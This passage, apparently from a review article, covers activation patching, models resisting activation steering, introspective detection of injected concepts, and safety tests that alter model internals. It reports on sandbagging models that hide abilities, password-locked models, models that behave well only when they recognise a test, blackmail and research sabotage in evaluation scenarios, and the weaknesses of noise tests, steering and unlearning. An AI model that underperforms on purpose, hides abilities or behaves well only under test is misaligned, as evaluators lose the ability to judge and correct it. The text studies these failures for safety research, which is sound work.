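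An experimenter can corrupt a component in a normal run (noising) or restore it in a corrupted run (denoising). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show why the choice matters, using an OR structure, in which component $A$ or component $B$ alone is enough to produce the answer. One can write such a circuit as

$$Y = A + B - AB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. There are four possible runs.

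| Run | $A$ | $B$ | Output $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $A$ has its normal value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only $B$ has its normal value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either of two components can produce the answer alone, noising just one leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero, even though noising both removes the answer. Denoising gives each a score of 1.

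The interaction accounts for the difference between the two scores. For $A$, with $B$ standing for the rest of the model, it is

$$I = Y_{\text{normal}} - Y_{\text{only }A} - Y_{\text{only }B} + Y_{\text{corrupted}} = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1.$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that for any single component of a transformer, the noising score equals the denoising score plus this interaction. Here the denoising score is 1 and the interaction is −1, so the noising score is 0. If the circuit needed both components instead, so that $Y = AB$, noising either one would score 1, denoising either one would score 0, and the interaction would be +1.

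The same example shows why interactions grow with the size of the patch. Suppose the corrupted prompt only weakens the signals, lowering $A$ by $s$ and $B$ by $t$. The output stays at 1 if either signal is at full strength, and falls to $1 - st$ when both are weakened, so the interaction is $-st$. If both signals fall by half, the interaction is −0.25, a quarter of its size when both are removed completely.

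Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction is at most the change in the component, times the change in the rest of the stream, times the greatest curvature of the later computation between the runs. If later layers respond linearly, the curvature is zero, so even a large patch produces no interaction. A response that is flat at first and then rises steeply is strongly curved, so a patch that crosses the edge of a plateau could involve a large interaction.

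The choice of prompts therefore affects which heads look important. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) on a verb-agreement task, where the two prompts differ by one word. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

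The largest discrepancy Vaidyanathan and colleagues highlight is for name mover 9.9. Restoring it in the corrupted sentence increased the margin by 2.575 logits, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the normal sentence (noising) reduced the margin by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281. The head ranks twelfth when measured by noising alone.

A negative interaction doesn't show which other heads are involved. Four of the listed backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four have negative interactions with the rest of the model, but three of them had about the same noising score with or without the name movers. Another backup, head 10.2, had a much smaller interaction of −0.07, but its score rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without the name movers.

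Denoising isn't a general solution either, because it can miss components that noising finds. The heads that detect the repeated name score close to zero under denoising, since the corrupted sentence has no repeated name and restoring one of these heads alone has little effect. Using more similar prompts brings the results of the two methods into agreement, but it can also hide components. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the names, noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26.

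Groups of components also interact, which affects the faithfulness tests used to check circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with outputs from sentences about unrelated names, and the correct name's margin over the wrong one fell by 3.68 logits. Patching only the 26 heads in the published name circuit lowered it more, by 4.75 logits, and patching only the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. So those 118 heads favour the correct name when the circuit is working, but push towards the wrong one when it isn't. A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, so it measures what those heads do only while the circuit is intact.

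Researchers can easily check whether a single patching score is misleading, because measuring one component's interaction with the rest of the model takes only four runs. Accounting for every group of components would take far more, since the 26 heads of the name circuit alone form more than 67 million groups of two or more.

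## A model that corrects itself while being steered

Most of the experiments so far measured a single prediction, but McKenzie and colleagues steered models throughout whole answers. They call a model's return to the question "endogenous steering resistance", and they counted only cases in which the model explicitly restarted its answer and then did better.

The researchers used 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet or calculate compound interest. For each answer, they picked an SAE latent unrelated to the question and added its direction to the residual stream at every token. They excluded the 100 latents most active in a normal answer to that question. They also excluded latents with abstract labels, because models have difficulty identifying abstract steering as abnormal.

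Weak steering may leave the activation on its plateau and change little, while very strong steering produces gibberish. McKenzie and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength for each latent until the model's first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 points out of 100. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the steered model openly started again, and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic.

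In one run, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a latent for human body positions. AE Studio, the company where most of them work, quotes the start of the answer in its article *Endogenous Steering Resistance*: "There are several ways to calculate probability depending on the position of the bodies." The model went on to discuss standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still brought in Snell's law, an optics rule unrelated to the question, although the article says the model completely ignored the distraction after the restart.

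### How often it happens

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. About half of these restarts (3.8% of responses) led to a better answer. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and corrected themselves successfully in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 responses, so the steering caused the restarts.

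The result doesn't depend on the judge or on sparse autoencoders. Llama-3.3-70B also had the highest rate with four other judge models. When McKenzie and colleagues steered with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles, 3.6% of 278 responses contained a successful correction (95% interval 2.0% to 6.5%).

The rate of silent recovery is unknown. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that looked for a gradual return to the topic, but a human reviewer gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to responses the judge had rated 8 or more. Some of those responses had never gone off topic. The researchers dropped this judge from their measurements.

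The study can't show that larger models resist steering better, because the models differ in training as well as size, and only one is large. McKenzie and colleagues also steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%, so the large model had a greater share of its layers left in which to respond. They chose that layer because it gave clearer results, and acknowledge that this could introduce bias.

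Other evidence on size is mixed. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering had less effect in larger Llama 2 models, and suspect that the extra computation weakens the added vector's effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in the Pythia family, with 5 of 23 concepts steerable in the 160-million-parameter model and 9 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that steering still had a clear effect in all five of the 24- to 72-billion-parameter models it tested.

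Llama-3.3-70B restarted much more often when McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence telling it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, it restarted in 31.7% of responses and succeeded in 14.8% of all responses. The share of restarts that succeeded hardly changed (51% without the instruction, 47% with it), so the model tried more often but was no better at correcting itself. McKenzie and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the model already had the machinery for self-monitoring. A more modest explanation is that an instruction-following model restarts more readily when told to.

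Training had a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that each contained an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and a new attempt. They trained it only on the text from the admission onwards, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed flat. They suggest that the model may have learned the form of self-correction without the ability, or that continued steering limits how good any second attempt can be.

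### Is the model reading its own words?

McKenzie and colleagues at first described the restarts as evidence of internal monitoring. To test whether the model was only reacting to its own off-topic text, they gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers as the start of its own response.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2–3%. (This is below the overall 7.4% because the test used only questions with long off-topic openings, which excluded those where the model had corrected itself early.) The off-topic words are therefore enough to cause a restart, without any disturbance in the activations. Steering also seems to interfere with the correction, since about 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared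 with about 50% under steering.

This control does not show whether the internal disturbance could also cause a restart by itself. Testing that would require disturbing a model's activations while its text stays on topic, and counting how often it still breaks off.

The other control concerns what happens after a restart. A few on-topic sentences might keep the model on topic, just as off-topic ones can lead it further astray. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered, and compared the relevance of text written under steering in three situations:

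| Text written under steering | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic opening from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The supplied openings, which were as long as the passages after the restarts, raised the score by 21.8 points. Natural recoveries scored 45.8 points above the baseline, so on-topic context accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

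McKenzie and colleagues offer several explanations for the rest. The wording of a correction may keep the model on topic better than ordinary on-topic text does. Restarting may also engage internal mechanisms that counteract the steering, or the model may use the disturbance to identify what to suppress. Selection could also explain part of the gap, because the researchers started from successful episodes, while the continuations after a supplied opening include any failures. The unexplained half is therefore weak evidence for an internal mechanism.

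### Twenty-six latents that contribute

McKenzie and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the model. They paired each question with its own unsteered answer and with the answer to a different question, and found 26 SAE latents whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. When they set all 26 to zero during steering, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and successful corrections fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. Zeroing random latents of similar frequency and strength left successful corrections at 4.2%, so the drop is specific to the 26.

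An early version of the paper called these latents "off-topic detectors". The final version calls them "self-correction-associated" because about half are no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, and some are less active. McKenzie and colleagues also ran the test on 20 new questions, zeroing the 18 latents that lean towards off-topic text separately from the 8 that lean the other way. Removing either group reduced successful corrections, whereas only the 18 should matter if the set were a detector. The researchers suggest the other 8 may play an inhibiting or gating role.

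The results on the new questions support the general effect more strongly than its details. The success rate was 5.0% without zeroing and 2.9% to 3.8% with it. Each condition had about 240 responses, so that is a difference between about 12 recoveries and 7 to 9. Zeroing all 26 latents appeared to lower the success rate less than zeroing either group, but this is probably noise.

During off-topic passages, the 26 latents were on average 4.4 times as active as in answers that needed no correction. This doesn't show whether they respond to the text or to the steering, because both are present in those passages. How much of the restarting depends on them is also unclear. With the latents zeroed, the model still restarted three quarters as often, but other parts of the model may have compensated, as they do when attention heads are removed.

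### Can a model tell that a concept has been injected?

Other experiments test whether a model can report a disturbance before it could infer it from its own text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for a word by recording a model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word, then subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, injected the vector, and asked whether it detected anything.

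An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order mattered because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

One of Lindsey's failed trials looks much like the restarts in Llama-3.3-70B. Lindsey added a vector for "amphitheaters" in a late layer of Opus 4.1. The model first denied detecting anything and began to describe its state as normal, but then it wrote the word "amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and reported an injection. McKenzie and colleagues would probably have counted something similar as a correction, but Lindsey doesn't count it as introspection.

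Unlike McKenzie and colleagues' questions, Lindsey's prompt also gives the model a hint that a concept may have been injected. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. So a model that can report an injection when asked to look for one might seldom notice it while answering an ordinary question, such as how to fold a sheet.

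Several groups have repeated the test on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first part of a conversation and asked about it afterwards. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that also process images and found that Gemma-3-27B did best. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained models to detect injections.

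| Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4–54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4–32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same model, after reading about how detection could work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B, with a blank image | 44.7% | 3 of 972 |
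| Qwen2.5-32B, trained to detect injections | 95.5% | 0% |

These rates can't be ranked against each other, because the strengths, prompts and criteria differ. The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are the average probability the model assigns to "yes", not a count of answers. Some of the zeros also come from few trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would produce no false alarms in 30 trials about 4% of the time.

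A model may also answer "yes" because the injection pushes it towards "yes" in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests for this by asking steered models questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the small models it covers, the shift towards "yes" undermines simple detection tests. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1. Lederman and Mahowald found little shift on plain factual questions, but more on questions that resembled the test. At a layer and strength where Qwen3-235B detected injections well, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It still said "yes" more often about injections, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say that a different model had been injected.

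*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the problem by asking models which of ten positions received an injection. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen3-235B can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is. When the model reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" about 75% of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

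Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such reports concern the model's internal state at all. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. When the models were also given the option to answer that the prompt had been manipulated, neither could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain these results.

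This distinction may not matter much for self-correction, because a model that detects only a mismatch could still stop and start again, whether the mismatch came from an injected vector or from sentences about body positions.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces how Gemma-3-27B produces its reports of injections. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The ability to detect injections depends on training after the initial stage of learning to predict text. Without that later training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one.

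A model's answers can also understate what it has detected internally. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read out intermediate predictions from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found a strong "yes" a few layers before the output that faded in the last two or three layers. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that, when added to Gemma, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

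Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the restarts. Its average accuracy on steered and unsteered trials was 75.2% when they simply asked it, so it retains some trace of an earlier injection. But accuracy fell to 37.9%, worse than guessing, when they asked after giving it the document that had helped Qwen. Nobody has tested whether this trace contributes to its restarts.

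Detection also gets worse when the model has something else to process. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the blank image with a picture of an unrelated object, Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. The share of trials in which it detected the concept, named it and didn't claim to see it in the picture fell from 34.7% to 2.7%.

### Protection against tampering, or interference with safety

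The self-monitoring instruction almost quadrupled successful corrections and requires no retraining, so McKenzie and colleagues suggest it as an easy-to-apply defence against tampering with a model's activations. The protection is limited, since about 85% of steered responses still contained no successful explicit correction with the instruction in place.

McKenzie and colleagues list inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's activations to make its answers more truthful, among the safety methods that resistance could undermine. Developers also steer models in audits before release, and a model that partly corrects for the steering could distort the result. An instruction that strengthens resistance to tampering might also strengthen this interference.

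A model trained to detect steering can be easier to steer than the original. Rivera and Africa tested this by steering models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. In all five models, the version trained to detect injections gave the intended wrong answer more often than the original. The rate rose from 21.2% to 34.8% in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B.

Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models produce incoherent text, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent but gave wrong answers. Rivera and Africa also think that fine-tuning weakened the models, and that the signal that lets a model report steering doesn't feed into the computation that produces its answer. This fits the gap that McKenzie and colleagues found between attempting a correction and succeeding at it.

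Both the hope and the worry go beyond the evidence, because McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards concrete topics unrelated to the question. They did not test steering towards honesty or harmful content, which they describe as the case that matters most for alignment. A model steered in either of those ways may stay on the subject and make no obvious mistake that it could react to. If restarts depend mainly on the model reading its own words, the results for unrelated topics may not carry over.

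## Safety tests and safeguards that alter a model's internals

Developers and outside evaluators already alter models' internals as part of safety work. They add noise to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, steer it to see whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test, and edit it to remove dangerous knowledge. In the noise and steering tests, it is reassuring if behaviour doesn't change, but self-repair and activation plateaus can produce the same result in a model that is hiding an ability or behaving well only because it recognises the test. The worry with knowledge removal is how much of the knowledge stays in the network and how easily it comes back.

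### Adding noise to expose a hidden ability

A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes detecting this by randomly changing the model's weights, which doesn't require knowing how the model holds its ability back. The changes should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, they may break the mechanism that suppresses the ability before they break the ability itself, which would raise the score.

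The researchers added Gaussian noise to the weights at about 100 strengths, stopping where the output became incoherent, and repeated the sweep with five sets of random numbers. They then calculated

$$\text{improvement ratio} = \frac{\text{best accuracy with noise}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}.$$

Honest models had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, depending on the model and benchmark, and sandbagging models had average ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. Most of the sandbagging models had been instructed to answer wrongly. Two were password-locked, or fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. In the most realistic case, Mistral Large was given a note that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at maths. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two noisy copies solved all 30.

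On multiple-choice questions, a model can get a high ratio without recovering its hidden ability. Phi-3-medium, whose ratio was 10.3, must have answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly without noise, whereas guessing among four options gives 25%. Noise that only made it choose letters at random would therefore have produced a ratio above 2.5. But guessing can't explain the results on maths problems with open answers.

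Later tests were less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team build five models and a blue team try to identify which were sandbagging. One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tasks. Another, Oak, underperformed only on a hacking test. The blue team judged one of the five models correctly when it could not train them, and two when it could.

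After the contest, the researchers tried adding noise to the models. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well, but the ratios varied so much that the two groups overlapped heavily. For models that were only following an instruction to underperform, the ratio had been about 2. Cedar's training may explain part of the difference, because scrambling a model's answers helps its performance less when it imitates a weaker model than when it gives wrong answers on purpose. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on it. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, which makes it more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

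Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, added noise to eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and recovered at most 3% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. In the largest model, that gap was 98 percentage points and answering at random would have recovered almost a quarter of it, so the noise must have left the lock intact. Tice and colleagues had kept the best of about 500 noisy copies for each result, which may be one reason they recovered more of the gap.

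In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) averaged over five trials instead. In models told to underperform, noise raised accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 29 percentage points in Qwen3-32B, 24 in Llama-3.3-70B and 9 in Mistral-24B, and lowered it by 1 in GPT-OSS-20B. The Llama result had a wide spread of 19 points. Two password-locked Mistral models scored about 16% with noise, compared with 50–57% when the researchers supplied the first words of the answer.

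Adding noise to a model's activations has had similar results. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) found it "surprisingly ineffective" in one test on a password-locked model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tuned the noise's layer and strength separately for each of three secret-keeping models, but the resulting answers still didn't significantly help an auditor guess the secrets.

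### Why a disturbance can miss a lock

Le and colleagues' own method shows how this can happen. They took the average difference between a model's locked and unlocked activations as a direction, then set the model's position along it to chosen values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state lay at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position was about 61% of the way between them, or roughly +31, and then rose steeply. (Measuring by accuracy exaggerates the steepness somewhat.)

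Zeroing the direction closed only 29% of the gap between the locked and unlocked states in this model, about a third on average, and just 6% in the 32-billion-parameter model. An evaluator who saw so little change might conclude that the direction had nothing to do with the lock. But zero is not a neutral value here, just as it is not on Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale. Setting the position along the direction to its unlocked value in five layers closed between 94% and 101% of the gap across the eleven models, while a random direction closed at most 1%.

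The lock was also redundant. When Le and colleagues selected the layers using only a few examples, the new set worked equally well, though only about 40% of its layers were in the original set. Noise that disables the lock in one layer may therefore leave enough of it working in others.

The method needs some examples of the model performing honestly, which an evaluator may not have. The examples must also match the kind of sandbagging being tested. A direction taken from models instructed to underperform recovered almost none of the ability in models fine-tuned to hide it.

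Niyigaba and colleagues instead deleted selected attention heads by zeroing them at the last token of the prompt. They selected heads whose activity became less correlated with that of related heads when the model underperformed. They tested four models with four ways of grouping the heads. In all 16 cases, deleting the selected heads recovered more ability than deleting random sets of the same size did on average, even when the random sets had the same number of heads in each layer. Accuracy when the models answered honestly fell by at most 1.25 points. A large gain is more informative than a small one because deleting heads can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, whereas the amount recovered varied so much between models that a small gain could still leave much ability hidden.

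### Suppressing the sense of being tested

In one set of 100 scenarios that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to act unethically, the model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time its output mentioned that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), released with the model, describes a steering experiment to find out whether the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

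The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired sentences, such as one describing an AI in a simulated test and one describing an AI in a conversation. The researchers steered the model away from each direction at every token. All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% with the most effective directions, but mostly stayed between 0% and 5%. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

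Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic takes these results as a sign that the model's good behaviour doesn't come only from test awareness. An earlier version of the model responded more strongly, and in some cases misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4.

As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE latents with the same length as the chosen ones. The random latents reduced talk of testing by less than the chosen ones did and produced no misbehaviour, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. The control is weaker for the four sentence-pair directions, because the researchers did not match their length to that of the random latents.

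Anthropic repeated the approach on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the 2026 system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one of the sentence-pair directions moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits. The rate was higher than Claude Opus 4.5's without steering but lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The other directions and the random controls had much smaller effects.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute applied Anthropic's method to GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports that as a control they also made directions from sentences unrelated to testing. One pair of sentences differed only in whether someone put a book on the top or the bottom shelf. Steering towards "bottom" typically led to blackmail,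 while steering towards "top" led to no blackmail and frequent remarks about being tested. The effect was about as large as that of a direction meant to suppress test awareness, and stronger steering did not always have a larger effect.

A random direction may also be too weak a control. The experiments on plateaus suggest that a random push can stay inside a plateau when a push of the same length, made from contrasting sentences, crosses its border. A fairer control would make pushes from many unrelated sentence pairs and adjust each one until it changed the model's ordinary predictions by the same amount.

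Steering a model in a random direction can also change its behaviour. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* steered a model towards or away from the idea that an automated grader was judging it. The model leaked information 72% of the time when pushed one way and 88% when pushed the other. With a random vector of the same length, the rates were 78% and 62%, also a difference of 16 points. In a second scenario, about letting someone die, the difference was 34 points for the grader direction and 6 for the random one.

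A direction that reliably changes test awareness may not be specific to it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering with SAE latents for sycophancy raised test awareness about as much as steering with latents for scheming. Anthropic considers whether its own directions might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, but thinks this unlikely because neither the sentence pairs nor the latents' labels refer to right and wrong.

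### When suppression changes nothing

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of 1,000 test scenarios, and the rate stays the same when researchers suppress its "being tested" signal. The signal may not have influenced this behaviour, which would be good news. But another component may have taken over the signal's role, or the suppression may have been too weak to move the model out of the range where small internal changes barely affect its output.

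In the invented figures below, the model in the last two cases would misbehave 12% of the time if it really stopped recognising tests.

| Measurement during suppression | Signal had no influence | Another component replaced it | Push stayed on the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour at the original strength | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| "Being tested" reading in a late layer (normally 0.90) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
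| A harmless habit shown only in tests (normally 90%) | 5% | 80% | 85% |
| Misbehaviour at three times the strength | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Misbehaviour with the replacement suppressed too | 1% | 12% | Unclear |

Measuring the signal again later in the network shows whether it is still absent. If it stays low and behaviour doesn't change, the signal probably had no influence. If it returns to nearly its normal value, the suppression failed, but this measurement alone doesn't show whether a replacement or a plateau was responsible.

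A harmless habit can serve as a positive control if researchers already know that it depends on the model's awareness of being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python type hints, which are optional notes in code, mainly when it was being evaluated. Steering made the model behave during evaluation as it would in ordinary use, even though the steering vector came from the model before that training. If a method can't remove a known test-only habit, its failure to change misbehaviour means little. Removing the habit is less conclusive, because the habit and the misbehaviour might rely on different copies of the test-awareness signal.

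Testing a range of push strengths can distinguish a plateau from a replacement. Misbehaviour should jump once the push crosses the plateau's border, but would stay at 1% if the replacement were complete. The test should also include pushes in the opposite direction, to check that the push controls test awareness. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering the model QwQ one way lowered its rate of test awareness from 17.7% to 0.8%, and steering it the other way raised the rate to 57.9%. Very strong pushes can damage the model's reasoning, so a jump in misbehaviour is weak evidence unless pushes of similar effect in unrelated directions fail to produce it.

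Joint removal, which suppresses the original signal and the suspected substitute together, tests directly for a replacement. Conditional co-ablation is one way to look for the substitute. The dose sweep should come first, because two changes that each stay on the plateau may cross its edge when combined, which would look like a replacement. This is why the last cell of the table is unclear.

A test with too few scenarios can also miss a large increase. With 100 scenarios instead of 1,000, a rate of 1% is a single response, and the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 5.4%, so the true rate could have risen fivefold without the test detecting it.

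Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 include some of these controls. The model remarked on testing less often, which shows that the steering had an effect, and results from an earlier version of the model show that the same approach can produce more misbehaviour. But Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error, and says that evaluators need more systematic methods. It also notes that some directions may affect what the model says about testing more than whether it recognises a test.

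Checking whether a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor substitute for a downstream measurement. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a marker when it recognises a test, whether or not it mentions the test. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. Steering with vectors was less effective, so a steered model might stop mentioning a test that it still recognises. A model might also notice the steering. Rivera and Africa found that training teaches models to turn many different injected vectors towards one shared "detection" direction, and they warn evaluators not to assume that steering goes undetected.

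### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers try to make a model forget hazardous information, such as knowledge useful for building biological weapons, while keeping its other abilities. This is called unlearning. The usual test of success is whether the model's accuracy on questions about the hazardous material falls to the level of guessing. But accuracy also falls if the knowledge stays in the weights but the model can no longer retrieve it.

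Retraining helps distinguish these cases, especially when the new training data don't contain the forgotten facts. If the facts return anyway, the network must still have held them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) reviews several studies in which this happened, some with small amounts of harmless, unrelated text. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that retraining on any of the harmless datasets tested partly reversed the unlearning. The effect was stronger when the data overlapped more with the material used for unlearning.

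Overlap in format may matter more than overlap in topic when retraining restores forgotten answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared retraining on texts about the same people or things in a different format with retraining on texts about other people or things in the same format. Only the texts in the same format brought the forgotten answers back. They contained none of those answers, so the retraining must have restored access to something the model still stored.

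*Erase or Hide?* (2025) gives a possible explanation, based on the model's internals, for why retraining can restore forgotten facts. It applied several standard unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until accuracy on those facts was 0%. Retraining that included some of the removed material raised accuracy to more than 60% in the worst case, and even harmless retraining restored knowledge in most of the models. The unlearning methods had mostly strengthened influences against the right answer and had done much less to weaken those supporting it. This resembles the erasure seen in the earlier experiments, and retraining can undo it without teaching the answer again.

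Redundancy makes it harder to truly delete a fact from a model. If several parts of the model store the fact, removing one may change nothing, and removing the most important ones may leave weaker copies that retraining can strengthen. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supports the idea that these remnants matter. Its method also targets the minor components of a model's representations, which account for little of their variation. Among models that had forgotten equally well before retraining, those treated with this method recovered less of what they had forgotten.

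Retraining can recover forgotten material that other tests fail to recover. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), special prompts, examples in the context, and lower numerical precision did not restore a 6-billion-parameter model's performance on the forgotten material, but retraining did. Tolerance of noise isn't a reliable sign of lasting removal either. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) added noise during unlearning, and these models generally recovered more hazardous knowledge after retraining on harmless data than models unlearned without noise. Both groups stayed well below the original model's accuracy.

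Some unlearning methods withstand retraining better than others. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) compared unlearned models on questions where guessing scores about 35%. Most scored above 45% after one round of retraining on similar data and about 50% after five. The paper's own method, which removes part of the internal representation by projection, stayed below 40%.

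Developers can also decide in advance where a model will store knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a 2026 study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, describes a way to confine knowledge with both useful and dangerous applications to separate modules that developers can switch off. This should work better than editing the model after training, if training keeps copies of that knowledge out of the rest of the network.

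Redundancy can also help, because a safeguard that several parts of a network can each carry out should be harder to remove than one that depends on a single part.

### Reading activations instead of changing them

Researchers can also look for hidden test awareness in a model's activations. Anthropic's interpretability team has developed tools that describe a model's internal workings in plain language, to make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

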